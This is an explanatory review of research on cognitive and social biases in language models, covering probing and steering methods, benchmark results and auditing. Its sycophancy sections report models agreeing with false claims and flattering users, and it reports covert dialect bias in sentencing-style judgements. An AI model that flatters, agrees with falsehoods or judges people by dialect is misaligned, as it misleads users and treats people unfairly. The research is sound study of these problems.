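In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary reviewing other researchers' experiments, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that models exaggerate human biases and that many social biases get worse with each model generation. Their view of progress is much more pessimistic than the results on belief questions would suggest.

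Marin-Llobet and colleagues' main evidence concerns covert bias. Models that describe African Americans positively when asked about them directly still judged speakers more harshly when dialect was the only clue to their race. Several models were more likely to assign a speaker a low-status job, or to recommend a conviction or a death sentence, when the same content was in African American English instead of standard American English. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on human preferences teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the underlying association in place. This would be another dissociation, because one kind of training reduces overt bias but not covert bias.

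They also describe a feedback loop in which biased answers influence people's decisions, and those decisions enter the text that trains the next model. But errors about probability shrank in Bini and colleagues' comparison, where rational answers to belief questions were 41 points more common in the newer models. These errors should have grown too if the loop were the main influence on every bias. Knipper likewise found fewer biased answers in larger models. The commentary's claim that models often exaggerate human reasoning errors is therefore too broad, even if its argument about social bias is right.

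The effect of training on a bias may depend on how easily the answer can be checked. Developers can reward the correct solution to a base-rate problem, and they can penalise any preference when a model is asked openly whether one race is better than another. A single judgement of a job applicant based on dialect looks acceptable, and the bias shows only in comparison with the judgement of an otherwise identical applicant who uses a different dialect. In many preference questions, too, each choice is reasonable alone and only the combination is inconsistent. If this account is right, one training process would remove the errors that are visible in a single answer and leave or strengthen the rest. Rewarding a model for consistency across pairs of questions would test the idea, because it should then reduce both covert social bias and inconsistent preferences.

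## Whether different biases are separate inside the network

Two biases that come from the same stage of training may still depend on different parts of the network. When a model's weights are public, researchers can look inside it for those parts. One large study sorted biases into two groups this way. The evidence for the groups is weak, because pushing the network in random directions reduced the biases about as much as pushing it in the directions the study chose. Studies of single biases have found more, especially on belief bias, where models partly confuse whether an argument is valid with whether its conclusion is true.

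### How probes and steering work

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. This list is the token's activation at that layer. To find out how a biasing element changes it, researchers run the model on many pairs of prompts, one with the element and one without, and record the activation h of the last token. They then subtract one average from the other:

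v = average h with the biasing element − average h without it

The mean-difference direction, v, is the first average minus the second. If activations had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1).

A probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt contained the element. Researchers train it on most of the pairs and test it on the rest, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

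Activation steering changes the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change to the activation. With α at 0.5, an activation of (4, 1) becomes (3, 1.5). If the model's answers are then less biased, the change must have affected them.

A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could probably tell whether a sum was written in French or German, even if the model did the arithmetic the same way in both languages. Steering is better evidence because it is an experiment, but a strong enough push may disrupt many abilities, so researchers need to compare it with random pushes of the same size. Steering also can't show that a model normally depends on a direction. To test that, researchers need to remove the direction or disable part of the network and see whether the bias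 disappears.

### Four families of bias

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both methods on four families of bias. They first measured the biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, using one existing dataset for each family.

| Family | Task | Measure | GPT | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Management problems covering 30 biases | Average shift caused by the biasing element, in points | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
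| Information processing | Choosing the better of two AI responses | Choices that depended on the order | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social | Questions about people, without enough information to answer | Correct answers ("cannot be determined") | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response | Opinion survey questions | First option chosen (36.8% by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

The judgement problems come from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The study had no human baseline.

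Huang and colleagues then added instructions meant to reduce bias, such as a reminder to rely on objective facts. Accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points on the social questions but fell by 1.1 on information processing and by 4.4 on judgement, where accuracy means giving the same answer as in the control. Among the judgement biases, accuracy rose by 6.6 points for framing but fell by 13.4 for the halo effect and by 21.0 for hyperbolic discounting, a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later.

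The response family seemed to improve most, by 40.5 points on a measure of whether choices depend on position. But in the example that Huang and colleagues give, the debiasing prompt also changed the order of the options. Suppose a model always answers that living standards will "get better". It picks the first option every time if that answer is always listed first, but only a third of the time if the order is random. The score would therefore improve even if the model ignored the instruction.

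### A probe that detected an instruction

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o-mini's weights, so the probes covered only Llama and Qwen. In the first version of the experiment, the control prompts included a debiasing instruction and the biased prompts did not. The probes were more than 99% accurate, even in the earliest layer, and did equally well on all 30 judgement biases. Huang and colleagues concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction, because a network should need several layers to compute anything as complex as a bias.

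In the second version, both prompts included guidance about the same mental shortcut. For judgement biases, one prompt said such shortcuts usually give reasonable answers, and the other said they can lead to systematic errors. Average accuracy was 99.8% for judgement, 98.2% for information processing, 99.2% for response and 93.9% for social biases. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the network represents the biases themselves.

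That conclusion goes too far. The two prompts still differ in wording, and the probe learns which prompt the model received, not whether its answer was biased. A model that followed the guidance and one that ignored it could give the same probe accuracy. The warning sign from the first version also remains, because if accuracy on judgement averages 99.8% over 80 layers, it can't be below about 85% in any layer, including the earliest. The probes can distinguish prompts that encourage a shortcut from prompts that discourage it, but this doesn't identify the cause of a bias.

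In one family, information processing, the guidance did not match the bias being tested. It concerned vivid events that are easy to recall, but the steering experiment measured whether the model's choice depended on the order of two options.

Probes trained on one model were no better than chance on the other (49.7%). Networks trained separately wouldn't be expected to store the same information in the same positions, so this result doesn't show that the two models handle bias differently.

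### Two proposed groups of biases

Huang and colleagues tried 31 steering strengths from 0 to 3 in several early layers, with 100 test questions per family. The best settings reduced bias by 26% to 32%.

| Family | Average reduction | Llama: layer and strength | Qwen: layer and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 27.9% | 15, 2.6 | 0, 3.0 |
| Information processing | 28.4% | 10, 3.0 | 0, 3.0 |
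| Social | 29.7% | 15, 1.7 | 10, 0.4 |
| Response | 26.0% | 15, 1.6 | 10, 0.3 |

Huang and colleagues propose that the bias families form two groups. Judgement and information-processing biases were hard to change with instructions and needed strong steering, so they may be deep-rooted shortcuts. Instructions and gentler steering did change social and response biases, so these may be shallower habits that models pick up when developers train them to behave well with users.

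The difference in steering strength is clearest in Qwen, but the two groups were also steered in different layers of that model. In an earlier, coarser search, layer 0 worked best for all four families, and eliminating the biases took strengths of 8, 8, 7 and 7. Most of the tenfold gap therefore seems to come from the choice of layer.

Task format could also explain the grouping, because each family had only one dataset and its own scoring method. The information-processing and response tests both measure a preference based on position, yet they are in different groups. One asks the model to compare two AI responses, and the other asks a short opinion question, which may be easier to influence. The family names are also misleading, because Huang and colleagues class framing as an information-processing bias, but the framing problems are in the judgement dataset. A fairer test would use several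 formats for each bias to see whether the grouping depends on the bias or the format.

The reduction of 26% to 32% also came with a loss of general ability. Llama kept almost all of its ability on 25 other benchmarks, but only at a steering strength of 0.1, where bias fell by 5% to 9%. Qwen lost an average of 19.0 points on them when steered against judgement biases at a strength of 2.2. In a preliminary test with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. Later settings did less damage, but a model that can't answer easy questions might stop showing a bias simply because it no longer understands what it is being asked.

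### Random directions also reduced bias

Huang and colleagues compared their learned directions with 100 random ones at a strength of 1.5. Across the eight combinations of model and family, the learned directions lowered the bias score (the share of answers that count as biased) by 0.116 to 0.130, and the random ones lowered it by 0.087 to 0.145. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. The random directions did slightly better in three of the eight cases, although Huang and colleagues say that theirs did consistently better. Directions at right angles to the learned ones also worked about as well.

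They also steered each family with directions learned from the others. A family's bias score changed by −0.14 on average with its own direction and by −0.13 with another family's (p = 0.61). Random directions had nearly the same effect, so the fact that one direction reduces four kinds of bias may not be evidence of a common process. A simpler explanation is that any push of this size disrupts the model's answers. A model so disrupted that it gave the same answer with and without an anchor would count as unbiased.

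The steering results therefore don't show that the two groups have separate mechanisms, or that all four families share one.

### Separable directions can run on shared components

Even a direction that passed these checks would not prove that a bias has its own mechanism, as shown by research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had Gemma-2-9B respond to 948 situations involving social pressure. The model played one of three roles: someone who agrees out of warmth, flatters to win approval, or agrees to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onwards, probes distinguished the three roles perfectly. The instructions for each role could explain this, but a probe was still 96.7% accurate when the model had no role and only the situations differed.

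Jain and colleagues then disabled attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between tokens. Of the 96 heads they examined, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other two kinds, but none was specific to flattery or to avoiding conflict. The results show a largely shared set of heads, although the paper's abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry".

Adding the direction for flattery to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, but removing the directions from a sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7%. A direction can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour even when the behaviour doesn't depend on it, perhaps because the same information is stored in several places. Producing a bias by adding a direction is weak evidence about how that bias normally arises.

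### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour affects related ones. They studied agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and praise of the user, using sums and simple facts that the models knew. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards false agreement changed false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by only 1.0. Steering towards praise changed praise by 9.3 points, with a side effect of 0.4.

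The cosine similarity between the direction for praise and the direction for either kind of agreement was below 0.2 in every layer. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. Together with the small side effects, this is good evidence that a model can agree more without praising more.

It is less clear that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Their directions were almost identical in early layers (0.99) and close to right angles by layer 25 (0.07). But a single agreement process could produce this pattern if the network also represents whether the claim is true. Let a be a direction for agreeing and t a direction, at right angles to a, for the claim being true. With balanced data, the direction for false agreement is proportional to a − t and the one for true agreement to a + t, so their cosine similarity is

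(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

In early layers, before the network has computed whether the claim is true, t is close to zero and the similarity is close to 1. Once t is as strong as a, the similarity is 0.

A single process could also explain the steering results. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Making it more agreeable overall could therefore only add false agreement, and making it less agreeable could only remove true agreement, so each change would seem to affect just one behaviour.

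A harder test partly avoids this problem. On questions about common misconceptions, the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so steering could raise or lower that rate. Steering along the direction for false agreement changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as true agreement. For the other direction, the ratio was 2.9. This suggests that the two kinds of agreement are partly separate, though less clearly than the first test does.

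### Belief bias in logical reasoning

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten Qwen and Gemma models for belief bias. They used 1,280 arguments like "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats", which is valid but has a false conclusion.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B correct, true conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B correct, false conclusion |
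|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

A believable conclusion raised accuracy on valid arguments by 39.1 points, and an unbelievable one raised accuracy on invalid arguments by 30.5 points. The size of the bias is the average of these two effects, 34.8 points.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then calculated one direction for judging an argument valid and another for judging a statement true. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity of the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity direction's similarity to the directions for two unrelated judgements was between −0.17 and 0.13. Models whose validity and truth directions were more similar tended to have a larger belief bias (p = 0.017). In some late layers, steering with the truth direction often reversed the model's judgement of validity, and vice versa.

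To separate the two judgments, the researchers added a vector equal to the model's average activation when judging validity minus its average when judging truth. At the best layer, this cut the bias in Qwen2.5-32B from 34.8 points to 7.2, while accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%. The strongest steering in CogBias, by contrast, made the model worse at its task.

The overlap can't fully explain the bias. Letting Qwen2.5-32B write out its reasoning reduced its bias to 9.6 points, but across the models, written reasoning did not clearly reduce the overlap. Some of the overlap may also come from the answers, because "true" and "valid" have similar meanings and steering worked only in late layers, where the model is close to choosing its answer.

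### Tracing belief bias to attention heads

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) looked for the components of GPT-2 Medium, a small, early model, that are involved in completing the simple argument "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Its main method was activation patching, which copies one component's activation from one run into another to see how much the output changes.

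Some early heads make the model more likely to repeat "B". A later head suppresses "B", and others carry "C" to the end of the sentence. Disabling this set of heads made the model worse with both letters and real words. When Kim and colleagues disabled all the other heads instead, the model still did well with letters and with true premises, but not with false premises such as "All people are blond". This suggests that other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, influence the answer when logic and belief conflict.

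The effect of replacing the first term, A, supports this. The term makes no difference to the logic, and replacing it had no effect on average when the terms were letters. When they were real words, replacing it reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.66 in log-odds, although the effect varied widely between arguments.

Both studies suggest that belief bias arises where factual knowledge affects logical judgement. This mechanism could be specific to belief bias, since it has no obvious connection to a preference for inaction or for a certain gain. But neither study measured other biases. The conjunction fallacy would be a good one to test next, because it also seems to involve a believable description outweighing a formal rule. If the vector that corrects belief bias also reduced the conjunction fallacy, the two biases would probably share part of their mechanism.

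### Tracing anchoring to parts of the prompt

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) studied anchoring in six small open models with about 100 million to 7 billion parameters. Valencia-Clavijo gave each model a random number, such as 10 or 65, asked whether the percentage of UN countries that are, for example, Asian is above or below it, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the model's probability for every answer from 0% to 100% and took the probability-weighted average of the answers, rather than sampling them.

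The study also measured how much the anchor contributed to these probabilities. It split each prompt into four parts: the opening scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the anchor. There are eight combinations of the other three parts, including none of them. The anchor's contribution to an answer, known as its Banzhaf value, is the average change in the answer's log-probability when the anchor joins each combination S:

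β = (1/8) × Σ [ln P(answer, given S and the anchor) − ln P(answer, given S)]

Valencia-Clavijo averaged β over all 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one. The table covers ten prompts per model.

| Model | Change in estimate from low to high anchor, in points | Prompts with a higher estimate | Prompts with a larger anchor contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 10 | 7 |
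| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.3 to 10.6 | 10 | 2 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 13.2 to 29.2 | 10 | 6 |
| Gemma-2B | 11.6 to 35.7 | 10 | 9 |
| Phi-2 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | −5.9 to 53.3 | 8 | 7 |

The high anchor raised the estimate in 58 of 60 comparisons. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift was 7.2 points, compared with 20 in the classic human experiment. That suggests weaker anchoring than in people, but the human participants answered a different question.

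GPT-Neo's estimates always rose with the anchor, yet the anchor's measured contribution usually fell. That contribution is an average that gives an answer of 5% the same weight as an answer of 95%, so it can fall even when probability moves from low answers to high ones. The fall therefore doesn't mean that GPT-Neo anchors in an unusual way.

The method also assigns credit to parts of the prompt rather than parts of the network, so it can show that a model is sensitive to the anchor but not whether the components that respond to the anchor also produce other biases. Valencia-Clavijo mentions that Li and Gao looked inside GPT-2 for the source of its tendency to choose the first option. Such order effects may partly come from the way attention favours early tokens.

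### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether two biases share a computation by disabling the components behind one and measuring the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues did something close to this when they measured side effects, but they studied kinds of sycophancy.

Take anchoring and framing. Researchers would need an open model that shows both, and tests with the same length, answer scale and scoring. Half the scales should run in the opposite direction, to control for response style. On half of the items, they would copy activations from control runs into treatment runs, one component at a time, to find the components that carry the anchor's effect. They would then disable those components and measure both biases on the remaining items. These invented results show how to interpret the outcome:

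| Explanation | Anchoring left | Framing left | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared components | 20% | 25% | Unchanged |
| Separate components | 20% | 100% | Unchanged |
| General damage | 20% | 25% | Much lower |

Researchers should also run the experiment in reverse, starting with the components behind framing, because framing might depend on all the components that anchoring needs plus others. As a control, they should disable random sets of components that change the model's output by the same amount overall.

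When one component is disabled, others may take over, as Jain and colleagues found for some pairs of heads, so disabling whole groups is safer. A shared component could also affect two biases in opposite ways, just as less noise would weaken conservatism but slightly strengthen framing. If disabling the components behind one bias reliably changes another in either direction, that would therefore be evidence of a connection.

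Omission bias and base-rate neglect would be an especially useful pair to study because models differ from people in opposite directions on them. Researchers could start with Llama 3.1, since only its chatbot version showed omission bias. The chatbot and pretrained versions share most of their structure, so they could copy activations from the pretrained model into the chatbot until the omission bias disappeared, then check whether the chatbot still used base rates as well as before.

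## What a finding about one bias says about another

If a model anchors more than people do, it is tempting to conclude that it will also show stronger framing effects. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The anchoring result would survive a change of wording or answer format.
2. Anchoring and framing share a cause.
3. The cause is about as strong in both tasks and pushes both biases in the same direction.
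4. The model in use behaves like the one that researchers tested.

The third premise matters because one cause can push two biases in opposite directions, as noise does with conservatism and framing.

When the cause of two biases is unknown, their correlation across models measures how well one predicts the other. If the correlation is r, a model that is one standard deviation above average on one bias should be about r standard deviations above average on the other. With normally distributed scores and an r of 0.8, such a model has a 91% chance of being above average on the other bias. In the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, the average correlation for eight biases was 0.17, which lowers the chance to 57%. Without the smallest model, the correlation was 0.05, which lowers it to 52%.

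### Ratings and bets

The first premise can fail even for a single bias. Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to trust an algorithm's predictions less than a human's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested for it in two ways, using eight GPT, Llama and Claude models available in mid-2024.

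In one test, eight models rated, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. All of them rated the experts higher on average, by 5.14 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 30.68 points (Llama 3 70B).

In the other test, the models saw ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert was the more accurate one in half of the trials, so an unbiased bettor would choose the algorithm half the time. The models chose it in about 70% of trials when the predictions were about students' performance or criminal reoffending. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the expert in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

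The ratings suggest a human-like bias, while the bets suggest the reverse. On the six tasks that appeared in both tests, six of the eight models favoured the human in one test and the algorithm in the other. The labels "human" and "algorithm" seem to cause these preferences, because the models had no consistent preference when both predictors were algorithms. But the tests differed in more than answer format, since only the bets came with a track record. A model could favour experts when it has no information about their accuracy and still give too much weight to an algorithm's successes. The two results may therefore be compatible, even though neither would have predicted the other.

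### The same judgement about different occupations

Changing the topic can matter as much as changing the format. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people from a 2019 study. Participants read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Other versions described butchers, firefighters and construction workers.

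The table shows how far the average rating fell below neutral.

| Occupation | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.72 | 2.19 | 3.00 |
| Butcher | 0.52 | 1.15 | 2.94 |
| Firefighter | 0.46 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Construction worker | 0.18 | 0.42 | 2.46 |

In the main statistical test, GPT-4o did not differ reliably from people on doctors or construction workers, but it was harsher on butchers and firefighters. A researcher who tested only doctors would call GPT-4o human-like and miss that it was about three times as harsh as people on firefighters. Claude was harsher than people on every occupation. Its gap with people was smaller for doctors than for butchers only because it almost always gave doctors the lowest possible rating.

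Vitali and Banaji see people and models as hypocritical because both use the share of men in an occupation in their own estimates, then condemn Person X for doing the same. In their main experiment, each model estimated whether the pilot was a man or a woman and then, in the same session, rated Person X's statement about doctors.

Some of the models' ratings are more consistent than this suggests. In a separate experiment, both models said in at least 99% of trials that no nurses perform surgery, whereas people tended to accept that some do. If no nurses did, anyone who had performed surgery would be a doctor, and Person X would be wrong to think the man more likely. So part of the gap could come from a different belief about nurses rather than a stronger bias, although this doesn't explain why Claude also rated the statement as extremely unfair.

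The models' own opinions may explain the differences among the other three occupations, since each model judged Person X most mildly on the occupation where it most often agreed with Person X. In 61% of trials, Claude agreed that the man was more likely to be a firefighter, but it almost never agreed about butchers or construction workers. GPT-4o agreed most often about construction workers (44%) and never about firefighters.

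The models' ratings did not always predict how they divided imaginary money. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents to one who thought the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 14 cents to the first and 15 cents to the second, despite its low ratings.

### A finding can expire

In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated their tests on six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average gap in trust had almost disappeared, and all six models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. Their bets were also much more accurate. The percentages below, converted from the published regression coefficients, show the chance of betting on the more accurate predictor in a typical task.

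| Models | Human more accurate | Algorithm more accurate | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% | 47 | 2.04 |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% | 29 | 2.62 |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% | 5 | 1.46 |
| 2026, larger | 96% | Over 99% | 3 | 2.13 |

The bias towards algorithms almost vanished when measured in percentage points, and the models now make few wrong bets. In log-odds, it fell by less than a third, although the newer estimates are uncertain (p = 0.06 for the smaller models). The models may therefore still have the old preference, but it has less effect now that they can tell which predictor is better.

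In both years, larger models tended to rate algorithms more favourably than smaller ones did, and to bet more accurately. These differences were more consistent than the direction of the bias.

### Do remedies transfer?

If two biases share a cause, a remedy that acts on the cause should change both. Knipper tested this indirectly by varying the detail in prompts for eight biases and collecting more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. Level 1 prompts gave only the basic question. Level 2 added context and restated the goal, and higher levels added subtasks, a description of a good answer and, at level 5, relevant facts.

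The table shows the percentage of biased responses. Interpretation bias means reading an ambiguous event as good or bad, and overattribution means blaming behaviour on someone's character and overlooking their circumstances. Representativeness means judging by resemblance to a stereotype, and the prospect theory items test whether a model avoids a gamble with possible losses even when the gamble pays more on average.

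| Bias | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 27.8 | 17.9 | 13.4 |
| Prospect theory | 45.8 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Interpretation | 44.5 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| Framing | 52.7 | 49.1 | 45.1 |
| Representativeness | 55.8 | 60.4 | 51.5 |
| Anchoring | 38.9 | 35.1 | 35.7 |
| Confirmation | 13.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 |
| Overattribution | 33.3 | 41.5 | 46.1 |
| Average | 39.0 | 36.8 | 34.5 |

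Detailed prompts halved availability bias but increased overattribution by 12.8 percentage points. A single process could still explain both effects. If detail makes a model rely more on the prompt, it will reduce bias when the added text points to the right answer and increase bias when that text draws attention to a misleading cue, such as a job candidate's irritable manner. Even so, no one could have predicted the effect on overattribution from the effect on availability bias.

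A model trained to reason also showed less of one bias and more of another. Llama 3.1 8B gave biased answers to 58.5% of framing questions, compared with 29.5% for a reasoning model of the same size that DeepSeek built on Llama. On confirmation bias, the reasoning model gave biased answers 21.7% of the time, compared with 8.1% for Llama.

The same remedy can also affect two models differently. *A Warning for AI Biases at Work* describes six experiments with 40,000 conversations, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without a two-sentence instruction to avoid bias. In five of the six, the instruction changed the two models' answers differently. In some of these experiments, it may have changed the average answer without changing the bias.

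The biases varied just as much. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite of the human endowment effect, and GPT-4 showed the opposite of human anchoring. GPT-4 gave biased answers 98.7% of the time on representativeness, compared with 8.5% for GPT-3.5, and 93.2% of the time on availability, compared with 19%. In the other experiments, though, GPT-4's biases were often smaller than GPT-3.5's.

Remedies transfer more easily between similar biases, though not reliably. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) found that training Llama 3.1 8B to avoid gender bias also reduced social biases not covered in the training. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a remedy learned on one small dataset raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.3% on 100 anchoring questions from another dataset. But *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tried four methods on ten models and found that reducing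 one kind of social bias often made another worse. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that one debiasing prompt reduced bias about physical appearance and nationality, made no difference for age or religion, and worsened bias about sexual orientation.

Huang and colleagues recommend a separate remedy for each family of biases, because their debiasing prompts helped with social questions but not with judgement problems. Bini and colleagues, however, found that a one-sentence instruction to act as a rational investor helped slightly with biases in both preferences and beliefs. A remedy that works on several biases does not prove that they share a cause, because steering a network in random directions also reduced several kinds of bias, probably by disrupting its answers in general.

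### Auditing a model

Suppose that a model scores +0.3 on anchoring and −0.3 on framing, where 0.3 means that the biasing element changes the rate of choosing an option by 30 percentage points. The average is

(0.3 − 0.3) / 2 = 0

which is also the average for a model with no bias at all. Yet in every 100 decisions of each kind, about 30 would come out differently because of an irrelevant number or a change of wording.

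Averaging the scores without their signs gives 0.3, but this counts random error as bias, as Malberg and colleagues' overall scores did. If each score has a standard error of 0.1, a model with no bias would still average about 0.08. It is safer to report each bias separately, with its sign and margin of error.

Two models can have nearly the same average bias but differ widely on individual biases, even when every score has the same sign. In Knipper's tests, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 gave biased answers 17.8% and 17.9% of the time on average. But o4-mini showed overattribution 34.4% of the time, compared with 10.6% for GPT-4.1, while on representativeness the rates were 28.1% for o4-mini and 47.3% for GPT-4.1. A company using one of them to screen job applicants would therefore get more overattribution errors with o4-mini and more representativeness errors with GPT-4.1.

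If one process produced both scores in the example, an auditor could estimate its strength from a few tests and predict the other scores, including the negative one. A fix for that process should also bring both scores closer to zero. If there are several processes, a good result on anchoring is no reason to expect a good result on framing, and a fix for one bias could leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Until the answer is known, auditors need to test each bias that could affect the intended use, in the format users will see, and repeat all the tests after any change to the prompt or the model.

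### Replacing human participants

Researchers who want to use models in place of people need the models to match human biases, including the weak ones. Pilli and Nallur tested whether GPT-4.1 does this for framing and status quo bias. They gave it each participant's characteristics and earlier conversation with a chatbot, and had it predict that person's choice.

This table gives effect sizes in Cohen's h for people who had just finished a demanding dialogue and for GPT-4.1 acting as a research participant.

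| Problem | People's effect | GPT-4.1's effect | Individual choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: risky choice | 0.73 | 2.45 | 60% |
| Framing: distance to a restaurant | 0.14 | 0.24 | 48% |
| Framing: public transport | 0.57 | 1.98 | 63% |
| Status quo: budget | 0.79 | 0.89 | 72% |
| Status quo: investment | 0.04 | 0.01 | 76% |
| Status quo: college job | 0.58 | 2.77 | 53% |

GPT-4.1 showed 1.12 times the human effect on the budget problem but 4.8 times the human effect on the job problem, although both test status quo bias. A correction based on the budget problem would hardly help with the job problem, because dividing the model's effect there by 1.12 still leaves 2.47, more than four times the human figure. The model was run at temperature 0, which may have exaggerated some of the effects.

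Predicting individuals' choices is also different from reproducing a bias. GPT-4.1 predicted choices best on the investment problem, where people showed almost no status quo bias. Replacing people's replies with random text barely changed its accuracy, so it seemed to use little of what they had said.

A more advanced model was not a better substitute for people. People showed a significant bias in six of the 12 combinations of problem and dialogue. GPT-4.1 showed one in the same six and in three others. GPT-5 matched people on whether there was a bias in only four of the 12. Bo and colleagues likewise warn that newer models may be less suitable for simulating people, because people still have biases that the models have lost.

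If a single process turned human biases into a model's biases, as in the averaged-human hypothesis with sharpening, researchers could measure its strength on a few problems and use that to correct the model's results on the rest. If there were several processes, they would need human data for each bias, and perhaps for each kind of problem. Until researchers know which is true, they can use models to try out wordings and find promising questions, but they still need human participants to support any claim about people.

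### Combining people with models

People and models can also decide together, which helps most when they make different mistakes. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, compared 18 models with people on judging whether news headlines were genuine. The researchers had altered half of the headlines by swapping groups, such as "men" and "women".

On the same headlines, the models showed at least as much ethnic bias as people but mostly weaker framing effects. Both people and models rated good news about White people as more believable than good news about African Americans. For genuine headlines, the difference on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.17 for people and averaged 0.24 across eight models. In the framing comparison, people often gave similar ratings to a headline about age and to its opposite, which can't both be likely, but the models rarely did. Someone who had measured only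 framing would have expected the models to be less biased about ethnicity too.

If a group gives the models' average answer a weight of w and the people's average a weight of 1 − w, its bias is

w × B(models) + (1 − w) × B(people)

If models have a bias of −0.3 and people have a bias of +0.2, mixing their average answers with a weight of w = 0.4 on the models' average gives a bias of zero. This cancellation is real, unlike the one in the audit, because both groups are answering the same question. But if the biases are +0.24 and +0.17, no mixture of the two averages can have a bias below 0.17.

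Adding more models doesn't solve this, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Abels and Lenaerts measured the overlap with a statistic called Q:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) / (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)

Suppose two judges are each right about 60 of 100 headlines. If they are both right on 36, both wrong on 16 and disagree on 48, with each right on half of those, Q is 0 and their errors are independent. If they are both right on 50, both wrong on 30 and disagree on 20, Q is 0.875. Average Q was 0.387 for pairs of people and 0.855 for pairs of models. One model's mistake on a headline is therefore a fairly good predictor of other models' mistakes on it, even though one bias is a poor predictor of another.

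Simple averages of eight people's judgments were right 61.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for eight models. A mixed group with the strongest models reached 67.8%, but its ethnic bias on genuine headlines was still 0.23. The researchers then used headlines with known answers to learn how much weight to give each person and model. Using the same weights for all topics raised the mixed group's accuracy to 77.2% and cut its ethnic bias to 0.13. Letting the weights differ for age, ethnicity and gender raised accuracy to 81.3% and cut the bias to 0.04. These improvements were possible because individuals differ, so the weights could favour people whose errors offset those of the models.

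If one process caused all of a model's biases, a group weighing the model's answers against people's could use the strength of that process to estimate how much to trust the model on new kinds of question. If there are several processes, the group has to learn the weights separately for each kind of question, since a model that deserves more weight than people on base rates may deserve less on moral dilemmas. Learning them separately is also safer while the number of processes is unknown, but it requires questions with known answers. Moral dilemmas and many choices between gambles have no known answers, so for these the group can only compare the models' bias effects with people's and decide which it would rather limit.
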